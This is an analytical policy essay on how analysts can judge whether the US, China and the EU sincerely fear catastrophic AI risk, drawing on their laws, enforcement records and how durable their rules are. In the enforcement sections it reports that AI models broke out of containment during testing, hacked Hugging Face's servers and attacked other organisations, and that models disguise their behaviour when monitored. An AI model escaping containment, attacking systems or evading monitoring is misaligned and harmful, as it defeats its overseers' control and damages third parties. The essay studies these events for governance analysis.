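| Compulsory test for self-copying | 5% | 33.5% | 6.7 | 82% |
| Independent testing of AI agents | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Security assessment of public chatbots | 90% | 93% | 1.03 | 41% |

Other motives weaken the evidence, almost to nothing in the last case, but the ratio stays above 1. It would fall below 1 only if fear made a government less likely to adopt the measure. China's target of 90 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices may be an example, since a government that expected to lose control of agents would probably deploy them more slowly.

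Rules that Beijing wrote for other reasons can also make later restraint easier. Singer and Sheehan write that the first content rules created a registration system for algorithms and gave CAC officials practice in dealing with AI companies. If China's leaders became more worried, they could use that system and experience to test for dangerous capabilities.

The desire for control may be compatible with fear of catastrophe. Lee asks whose control Chinese leaders mean when they say that AI must stay under human control. If they mean the party's, that matters a great deal to Chinese citizens. But a party that tolerates no independent centre of power also has reason to fear AI that obeys nobody. A foreign government worried about runaway AI could find that fear reassuring even if it dislikes the motive.

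## Whose beliefs a law reveals: leaders, legislators, interest groups or the public

California's legislators passed SB 53, but the president will have much more say than they will in whether the United States races China to build a dangerous AI system. An analyst in Beijing who is convinced that the legislators fear catastrophe still has to judge how far that is evidence that the president fears it too.

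A state law may reveal very little about whether the president is concerned about catastrophic risk. Suppose an analyst thinks the president has a 50 percent chance of being concerned if California's legislators are, and a 30 percent chance if they aren't, since they all hear from some of the same scientists. If California enacts a narrow duty on loss of control, the analyst's estimate that the legislators are concerned rises from 40 percent to 80 percent, as in the earlier example. The estimate for the president rises only from 38 percent to 46 percent.

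### Whether open politics gives a government away

Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states which want only security can usually recognise one another. Much of the evidence comes from domestic politics. In an open democracy, parties, ministers and lobby groups argue about policy in public, so a government with aggressive plans would have to win support for them at home while hiding them from rivals abroad. When a country legislates on AI, foreign diplomats can study the hearings, amendments and vetoes as well as the final law.

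Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, thinks this is far too hopeful. He argues in a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, that even in the United States only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep those plans secret and can lie if asked. Elected leaders can also use their authority on security to get the policy they prefer. Knowing a state's goals may not help either, because a state that wants only safety might seek it by eliminating its rivals. The government in the earlier example that feared superintelligence and built it anyway also combined harmless goals with dangerous plans. Rosato adds that intentions change, because new leaders arrive and old ones reconsider.

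Kydd's argument works best for rules on companies, which legislatures debate in public, and Rosato's for a secret military programme or a president's private decision to speed one up. But Rosato sets a high standard when he says that states can't be *confident* of each other's intentions. In the earlier example of a race, country A needed only an 11 percent chance that B would hold back, so evidence far too weak to satisfy Rosato could still change what A does. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's longer article on the subject in *Correspondence*, published in the journal *International Security*.

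### Three questions about a rule

An analyst who wants to know whose beliefs a rule reflects can ask:

1. Who proposed it?
2. Who could have blocked it, and did they try?
3. Did the country's leaders give up anything to get it?

Letting a popular rule pass reveals little about a leader's beliefs compared with overruling an ally or spending money the leader wanted for something else.

SB 53 is primarily evidence about the beliefs of Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced it. Governor Gavin Newsom could have vetoed it, as he had vetoed SB 1047, so his signature shows that he accepted this version. He gave up little by signing, since legislators had already removed the provisions that companies most disliked. The president had no part in the law. Governor Kathy Hochul accepted New York's RAISE Act only in a weaker form, so the original text is better evidence of its sponsors' beliefs than of hers.

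The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which then needed the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. Its systemic-risk duties therefore show what a broad coalition could accept. They are weaker evidence of what any one leader believes, including the heads of government who would have to fund a European attempt to join the AI race.

### American voters and their president

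Americans were uneasy about AI well before the 2026 elections. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

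The Gallup question is useful because it includes a trade-off, though respondents didn't have to give anything up. It also combines safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records and someone worried about extinction could both have said yes. A foreign analyst therefore can't treat the 80 percent as a measure of fear of catastrophe.

By September 2026 AI had become a major election issue, partly because companies were building data centres in small towns, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't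 seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly.

None of those three complaints is about catastrophe. If the new Congress passes an AI law, foreign analysts should apply the motive test to it before they conclude that American voters fear losing control of AI. Requirements for power supplies and companion chatbots would match what candidates promised. A requirement to test unreleased models for loss of control would need some other explanation, such as the beliefs of the legislators who wrote it.

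President Trump sounded much less worried than the voters. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but didn't say which. The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). He also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

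Leaders can also deny fear without meaning it. Xi was due at the White House later that month, and admitting fear would have weakened Trump's position in the talks. But Trump's remarks carried some political risk, because an election was seven weeks away and voters in both parties had doubts about AI. That makes them slightly better evidence than most such statements. They show most clearly that he valued winning the race, which a president can do whether or not he believes in the danger.

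Trump's tone soon changed. On 29 September, days after the summit that produced the AI dialogue, the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports.

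Trump may have changed his mind about the danger, or drawn a lesson from the election, or wanted a success to announce after the meeting. Observers can't tell which, because he gave up almost nothing in any of these steps. Requiring tests before release would reveal more, because in May he was reluctant to accept even voluntary ones.

### From Chinese scientists to Xi Jinping

Chinese scientists have warned of catastrophe for years, but foreign analysts have difficulty finding out who above them agrees. Sheehan explains that academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy because they fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company executives often dominate the American debate. Analysts can trace part of the Chinese academics' influence by following one phrase, that AI should stay under human control.

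| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms for AI | September 2021 | The science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan | AI should always be under human control |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Xi, as a proposal to other countries | The same phrase |
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | The party's top leadership | A call for a system to oversee AI safety |
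| World AI Conference speech | July 2026 | Xi | The phrase again, with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| *Qiushi* article | November 2026 | The party's theory journal, and an author with no stated post | A warning about human survival |

Xue signed the 2023 paper that warned of extinction, alongside Andrew Yao, so at least one person close to the origin of the phrase took the danger seriously. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, but that was three years before his paper on machines that improve themselves, so the lecture is poor evidence that the leadership heard the paper's argument. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for research to shift urgently towards safety.

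Even the scientists' own beliefs are not easy to establish. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent Chinese experts avoid contradicting party guidelines, that some may be repeating a message officials gave them, and that others may want to look like visionaries. But most of the statements it examines were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners. How the scientists spend their budgets is more informative. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang Tiejun, who chairs a similar institute in Beijing, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but his institute has produced little safety research.

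The Third Plenum decision, the 2024 blueprint discussed earlier, has the most authority of the texts in the table. It sets policy for the whole party, and nobody could have added the clause on AI against the leadership's wishes. The official English version uses the phrase "oversight systems", but Sheehan's more literal translation is "an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds closer to binding rules. The leadership does badly on the third question, because more than two years later it had given up little to carry out the clause and had imposed no binding duty on loss of control.

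Xi's speeches come next in authority, but "human control" can mean several things. In the July 2026 speech, as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi asked for attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks". Fang Binxing, an engineer who helped build China's internet censorship system, uses the same Chinese word for "derivative" when he describes AI agents that do things people neither wanted nor authorised. In a November talk reported by Guangming Online, Fang proposed letting AI improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. If Xi used the word in Fang's sense, the speech was partly about runaway AI.

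In a *People's Daily* article that August, Chen Zhimin interprets Xi's phrase more mildly, as requiring respect for human dignity and rights so that algorithms don't replace human judgement or become tools for manipulating society. A leader could want that without fearing catastrophe. Chen also quotes the next sentence of the speech, in which Xi objects to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI. This is a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

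In an interview with Thompson, Sheehan says China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries. He argues that American commentators treat each accident or breakthrough as a sign that human-level AI is near, while China's leaders look at the same events without assuming this. If Sheehan is right, Xi could approve strong language about control without having decided that the worst case is likely.

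### How much weight the *Qiushi* warning deserves

The article in *Qiushi* went well beyond Xi's wording. Just before its warning about an "intelligence explosion", it reported signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. Sheehan found the language strong, but according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the term translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI that rapidly improves itself. Under either reading, the rest of the sentence describes a threat to human survival.

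Articles in *Qiushi* vary in rank, and some readers may take the November warning as only the journal's opinion. Manoj, who writes a newsletter on Chinese state media, describes an issue that opened with a speech by Xi. The November warning appeared under the name Qing Yuan, with no post or institution listed. An analyst who quotes only that warning would miss an article the journal had published in May by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy. In Sinocism's translation, Yu presents faster AI development as a strategic question for China.

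A related party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, had published nearly the opposite view in June. In it, Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without a mind of its own and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. So the party lets its journals print different opinions, and publication in one of them doesn't prove that Xi agrees. Two months before the *Qiushi* article, a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

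Still, the warning was intentional. On 27 November the journal's website published extracts from the article, including the full sentence about human survival. The editors would probably have left it out if their superiors had objected in the previous eleven days. The leadership at least tolerates the claim, which a sceptic would not have expected a few years ago.

The recommendations in the second extract are much less dramatic. They call for safety limits that nobody may cross, but also for room to experiment in industry, and they propose that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Someone who expected a catastrophe soon would probably not start with these subjects, although the author explains that rival blocs can't agree on anything harder yet. The article also praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which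 China helped to establish in Shanghai in 2026. A danger that no country can manage alone is a good argument for such a body, so the warning also has a diplomatic benefit.

Some newer texts come from people with less interest in diplomacy. Writing in *Guangming Daily* that month, Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, pointed out that models may disguise their behaviour when they detect monitoring, and argued that safety must be built into a system's structure because a capable model can get around limits added afterwards. The ministry is among the bodies that usually favour moving fast on AI, so Fan's essay is better evidence that concern is spreading than another speech by a safety researcher would be. But the essay was part of a popular science series, and no minister had to agree with it.

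### Whether public pressure weakens the evidence

If voters demand an AI law, a leader who signs it may only be responding to them. Suppose a president who fears catastrophe would sign a certain law 90 percent of the time, while a president who doesn't would sign it 80 percent of the time if voters wanted it and 20 percent of the time if they didn't care. An observer who initially sees a 40 percent chance that the president fears catastrophe should raise that estimate after the signing to 43 percent if voters wanted the law, and to 75 percent if they didn't care. Signing against public opinion would be even stronger evidence of concern.

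The opposing argument starts from Rosato's point that leaders change. A rule that depends on one president's convictions could disappear with that president. For example, a president might be 90 percent likely to keep the rule but have an even chance of losing office to someone only 30 percent likely to keep it. The rule would then have a 60 percent chance of surviving the election, whereas a rule that voters insist on might have a 75 percent chance whoever wins. Schultz's *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* contrasts two accounts of how democracy affects international crises: institutions limit what leaders can do, or they reveal to rivals what leaders want. Public pressure for an AI law can make the law constrain leaders more but reveal less about what they want.

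A rival deciding whether to hold back may care more about whether voters would constrain a leader than about what a law reveals of anyone's beliefs. But voters can hold leaders only to what the voters themselves want, and in 2026 American candidates talked mostly about jobs, household bills and children. Those voters might punish a president who let data centres raise the price of electricity, but never notice if a president dropped a test for loss of control over AI. A president can also try to change voters' minds, as Trump does when he says that "whoever wins AI, wins".

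Public pressure matters in China too. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two small surveys in which about a dozen Chinese policy advisers ranked seven AI risks. Jobs rose from sixth place in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest, which included catastrophic risk. Several advisers separately told Sheehan that online anger over driverless taxis in Wuhan had changed how officials thought about jobs. Official documents then began to discuss the effect on jobs more bluntly, and one city's labour authorities publicised a ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job.

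The Chinese public puts no similar pressure on Beijing over runaway AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews, says most Chinese people are very positive about AI and hardly aware of talk about human extinction. So if Beijing imposed a strict duty on loss of control, foreign observers could rule out public pressure as the main reason and learn more about what its leaders believe. But public anger would not stop those leaders, or their successors, from dropping the duty if they later changed their minds.

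## Comparing enforcement with the text

A government can drop a legal duty without repealing it by no longer enforcing it, and few people will notice. Besides learning what a law requires and who wanted it, an observer should therefore check whether and how officials have enforced it.

Enforcing a law is often better evidence of sincere concern than passing it, because the legislature votes once but each enforcement action takes new effort and risk. An agency that questions a company has to find people who understand the answers, annoys a powerful firm and may lose in court. Enforcement also shows officials' priorities, because no agency has enough staff to enforce everything. Officials have to pursue some provisions and neglect others, and they seldom make that choice with a foreign audience in mind.

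But enforcement has side benefits too. A fine brings in money, and going after an unpopular company can win votes. An observer can allow for this in four steps:

1. *Count the actions*, keeping letters apart from orders and fines. A request for information may take an official a few days, while a formal investigation can occupy a team for years.
2. *Sort them by harm.* A fine for an unlabelled video is not evidence of concern about catastrophe, even if the same law mentions catastrophe elsewhere.
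3. *Note the targets.* A government gives up more when it acts against its own leading developers than when it acts against foreign ones.
4. *Allow for time and coverage.* Three inquiries in four months is a faster pace than ten in five years, and a duty that covers six companies will produce fewer cases than one that covers sixty.

### China's register of AI services

China has the longest record. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that 748 generative AI services had registered with the CAC by the end of 2025, and that another 435 applications that draw on registered models had completed a separate filing. The rules took effect in August 2023, so the CAC registered an average of about 26 services a month.

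Each application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages, in which the company explains where its training data came from, how the model did on content tests, and what will happen when the model produces forbidden content. The registered services alone account for at least 74,800 pages. Companies that skip or fail registration risk removal from app stores, fines or suspension under a revised Cybersecurity Law. The revised law took effect in January 2026 and put AI governance into a Chinese statute for the first time.

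Almost all of this effort is about content. The technical standard behind the tests offers only advice on loss of control and weapons, so a company could register a chatbot without showing that it would refuse to help someone make a pathogen. The CAC's enforcement campaigns have had a similar focus. One that began in April 2025 targeted misuse of AI, including rumours, impersonation, pornography and missing labels.

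The register leaves out the companies that failed or gave up, so it understates how much the rules have held back. Most of the burden falls on Chinese companies rather than their foreign rivals.

Beijing has also taken expensive action over AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, for $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country and, in April 2026, ordered the companies to abandon the deal. The intervention may well have frightened founders and investors. Sun interprets it as a warning to companies that try to take AI capabilities abroad, so it is evidence of concern about technological sovereignty.

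The register makes China's lack of a duty on loss of control slightly stronger evidence of indifference. In the earlier example, this lack lowered an observer's estimate that the government was concerned only from 40 percent to 33, partly because a concerned government might not be able to write or administer such a duty. A government that has vetted 748 services clearly has the staff and the procedures, although it may still lack people who can test a model for deception. If the observer now thinks that 60 percent of concerned governments in China's position would have no such duty, instead of 70 percent, the estimate falls to 30 percent.

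### The European Union's first four months

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It first used these powers that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The table lists the actions that were public by early December.

| When | Step | Targets | Subject |
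|---|---|---|---|
| August | Requests for information | Some developers of the most advanced models | Theft of models, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release |
| August | Requests for information | More than 30 companies | Copyright |
| By mid-October | Requests for information | OpenAI and Anthropic | How they contain and test models |
| November | Further questions | OpenAI and Anthropic | Escapes from containment, effects in the EU, changes made since |
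| December or January | Formal investigations, reported but not yet open | OpenAI and Anthropic | The escapes |

The larger number of letters about copyright is weak evidence that Brussels cares more about copyright than about catastrophe. The copyright duty covers all providers of general-purpose models, while the systemic-risk duties cover far fewer companies. Some copyright breaches are also easy to spot, because a company either has published a summary of its training data or hasn't. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, also told Euractiv that some leading developers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

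The EU's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents that the companies disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient.

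The November questions went further. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, independent scientists helped to write them, and the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment. The Commission called these "loss-of-control incidents". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is probably the best evidence of concern in the series, because a model that is hard to monitor has not yet harmed anyone and attracts little press coverage. A Commission that only wanted to look firm after a public accident could have asked about the accident alone.

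Still, requesting information takes little effort, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were close. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the decision could slip to January and quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Chinese outlet Jiemian covered the story the next morning in *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (界面, 2026). A reader who saw only that headline might have thought that two investigations were already open.

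Both companies the Commission questioned are American, so protectionism could explain the questions. The subject of the questions is evidence against this, and so is the fact that both companies had reported real break-ins. A similar accident at a European developer such as Mistral would provide a better test. If the Commission then asked the same questions with the same urgency, protectionism would explain very little.

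Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes complaints within the EU that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to escalate as far as fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check them. Whether the AI Office hires people who can check these declarations will be better evidence of sincere concern than the number of letters it sends.

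### Whether a research exemption blocks the inquiries

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think it doesn't, because both escapes happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg countered that an escape could show that the company had failed to assess risks properly during its internal research. Treating a break-in at another company as part of an experiment also seems odd, but a court might decide that the act's wording requires it.

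An investigation on such uncertain legal ground would be stronger evidence of concern than one on safe ground. Officials who didn't care about loss of control could use the exemption as an excuse to do nothing. Going ahead would risk an embarrassing defeat and a quarrel with Washington, which opposes international regulation of AI. If a court later stopped the case, foreign observers should attribute that to how legislators wrote the act, since the ruling would be very weak evidence of what officials believed in 2026.

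### The American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders can't yet see much of what the state has received, because incident reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Fines will be easier to see, because the attorney general has to seek them in court.

In the best-known decision under SB 53, California said that the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet the act's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That interpretation is at least plausible, because most of the act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the one on deceptive models excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original, stricter bill.

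By contrast, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under European law, though similar incidents in future may not be. The same event led to an inquiry in Brussels but no action under California's SB 53. An analyst in Beijing who compared only enforcement might think Californian officials were less worried, but different legal thresholds explain most of the difference in enforcement.

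California's later behaviour supports that explanation. In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards, following up Newsom's September order to its agencies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But releasing plans takes little effort, and a governor with no fear of catastrophe might have done the same after a summer of news about rogue agents.

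A less visible sign is who works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report on implementing SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote discusses how the state should triage incident reports and get enough information about serious ones. Another of its writers has since moved from Oxford to that office. Hiring someone who has studied how to handle incident reports suggests that the office plans to act on them, although one appointment is weak evidence.

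New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's audit requirement in 2028, so the lack of enforcement so far is not evidence of how seriously either state takes catastrophic risk.

### Voluntary pledges

Voluntary pledges show what companies do when nobody can fine them. Developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, compliance was patchy by 2025, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises.

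In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a pledge closely modelled on the Seoul one, through an industry alliance within the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. China's AI safety association ran a second round in July 2025, with slightly more in the pledge about frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign. DeepSeek may have objected to the new wording, lost interest or had some unrelated reason.

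The Chinese government had promised nothing itself, so its response to these failures is better evidence of its concern than the companies' conduct is. California and the EU have made publishing or reporting on safety a legal duty, backed by fines, while the Chinese pledge was still voluntary when its second round began. Even without a new law, the academy could publish a list of which companies had kept the pledge. That would be easy, but it would embarrass some of the country's leading companies, and a government that saw the pledge as only for show would have no reason to do it.

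### Reading silence

A sincere government's law may have led to no fines or investigations because no accident it covers has happened yet. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of an incident that the law covers, and that a concerned government would act on 80 percent of such incidents and an unconcerned one on 10 percent. The table shows how a year without any action should change the view of an observer who initially sees a 40 percent chance that the government is concerned.

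| What the observer knows | Probability of silence if concerned | Probability of silence if unconcerned | 40 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident occurred | 1 | 1 | 40 percent |
| Nothing about incidents | 0.84 | 0.98 | 36 percent |
| An incident occurred | 0.2 | 0.9 | 13 percent |

A lack of enforcement can be strong evidence that a government is indifferent to catastrophic risk if there was something to act on, but it can mean nothing if there wasn't. Enforcement after an incident would raise the estimated probability that the government's concern is sincere to 84 percent.

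An incident record lets the observer choose the right row. The most useful records come from sources the government doesn't control, such as companies' own disclosures, the victims of an attack, outside testers and regulators in other countries. For each incident, the observer has to find out whether the law covered it and whether the regulator knew about it. The Hugging Face hack belongs in the last row for the EU, which acted, and in the first row for California, whose law apparently didn't cover it.

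Some incidents don't clearly belong in any row. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The lack of a penalty could mean that officials were lenient, that they thought no report was due, or that they were still deciding. If the Commission clarified the threshold and then did nothing when companies failed to report similar incidents, that would be some evidence against the sincerity of its concern.

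China's silence is the hardest to interpret because its rules set no reporting duty specific to frontier models, so a foreign observer may never learn of an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. The tests that Hu Naying described in October, in which some frontier models attacked real systems, are one of the few public records available. The CAC could ask developers what they changed in response, as the EU did after the Hugging Face incident, without a new law.

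## Whether the rules will last

A rule that officials enforce today may be gone in three years. If one parliament passes a burdensome duty to guard against loss of control of AI and the next repeals it, the original vote is still just as good evidence of its supporters' fears. But a rival country that slowed its own AI development because of the duty has lost the assurance it relied on.

### How durability bears on belief, payment and matching

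How long a law lasts matters most when judging whether a government will make sacrifices to reduce the risk. If a duty requires a government to give up 3 units a year, it gives up 30 over ten years, but only 3 if ministers drop the duty after one. Whether the law shows that the government believes in the risk depends on how easy repeal looked when the law passed, because an unconcerned government could adopt a rule it expected to drop soon.

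A law that is hard to repeal is not evidence that a government would match a rival's restraint, because a government that planned to do so would want to be able to repeal the law if the rival raced ahead.

A law's durability can still decide what the rival does. In the earlier example of a race, B's narrow duty on loss of control raised A's estimate of the chance that B would hold back to about 22 percent, and A needed 11 percent to hold back too. Suppose A needs B's restraint to last four years, and B will race as soon as the duty is repealed. If the chance of repeal is 10 percent each year, the duty has a 66 percent chance of lasting four years, and A's estimate falls to 14 percent, which is still enough. If the chance of repeal is 20 percent each year, A's estimate falls to 9 percent, and A races. In both cases, A still thinks there is a 72 percent chance that B is concerned.

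B's rules would not need to be as durable if A could count on a warning before they ended. A repeal that takes eight months of public debate gives A time to prepare to speed up again before B gets far ahead, but A would learn of the repeal only afterwards if B's leader could end a rule with a signature.

### Legal forms, from easiest to hardest to undo

| Legal form | Example | Who can undo it | Vote needed | Likely time |
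|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | US presidential orders on AI | The president or a successor | None | A day |
| Agency guidance | China's 2026 guidelines on AI agents | The agencies that issued it | None | Days or weeks |
| Interim ministerial measure | China's 2023 generative AI measures | The ministries that issued it, or the State Council (China's cabinet) | None | Weeks or months |
| State statute | California's SB 53 | The legislature and governor | A majority in both houses and a signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months |
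| National statute in China | The Cybersecurity Law | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | A majority of members | One session or several |
| National statute in the United States | None yet on frontier developers | Congress and the president | A majority in both houses, usually 60 of 100 senators, and a signature; two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months or years |
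| EU regulation | The EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, on a proposal from the Commission | A majority in Parliament, plus 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population | About eight months or more |

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. States cannot repeal their own statutes as easily, but Congress can preempt those statutes.

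The order of the table depends on the country as well as the legal form. A Chinese ministry, the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee all answer to the same party leadership, so moving a rule from a ministerial measure into a statute makes it only somewhat harder to undo. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee amended 15 laws in a single decision, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In the United States or the European Union, repealing a statute requires the agreement of people who don't answer to one another.

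### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU has already postponed some of the deadlines in its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of the EU approved it on 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

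| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
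| Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus left the systemic-risk duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Its only change to that chapter is procedural. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The EU's decision to leave these duties alone is only weak evidence of concern, because the official reason for delaying others didn't apply to them. That reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, supports this. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard came out only in October 2026. The systemic-risk duties didn't have to wait for either, because companies could use the Code of Practice and the Commission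 enforces the duties itself. If, for example, 90 percent of concerned governments and 75 percent of unconcerned ones would have left the duties alone, an observer who had put the chance that EU leaders were concerned at 40 percent should raise it to 44 percent.

The omnibus is better evidence that large cuts to the act are difficult. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act overregulates and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Critics like Raposo wanted much more from the omnibus but mostly got extra time.

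The EU mostly eased AI duties that hadn't yet started. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide, concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, which is slightly too generous because the guide's own list of changes includes a weaker duty on AI literacy. Companies had been obliged since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take steps to support this. If American legislators also mostly ease duties that haven't started, Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, are at more risk than the reports California already requires.

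The systemic-risk duties could also come to cover fewer models without any change to Articles 52 to 55, so an observer who checked only those articles would miss the reduction. The Commission can change the duties' threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note. Raising it to 10^26, the figure in the American state laws, would end automatic coverage of models between the two thresholds. There could be good technical reasons to raise it, and the Commission could still add individual models below the new threshold.

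### China's interim measures and its unwritten AI law

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have no expiry date and have been in force for more than three years. In practice, "interim" in the title means that the ministries expect to revise them.

A comprehensive AI law would rank higher. According to Singer and Sheehan, discussion of one grew while Beijing felt technologically strong, and the government delayed its plans when it turned to catching up with ChatGPT. In 2026 officials returned to the subject repeatedly:

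- *March*: Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- *May*: the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. The Standing Committee's own plan, published the same day, listed AI only among projects that it might review if circumstances allowed.
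- *July*: a spokesman for the planning commission said that it would speed up the "AI Law", IT Home (2026) reported.
- *August*: a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to AsiaOne.
- *November*: another planning official promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

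The Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November passed laws on corruption and Antarctica but none on AI. These statements all announce the same plan, so together they are little more evidence than one of them would be alone. A published draft would be much more informative.

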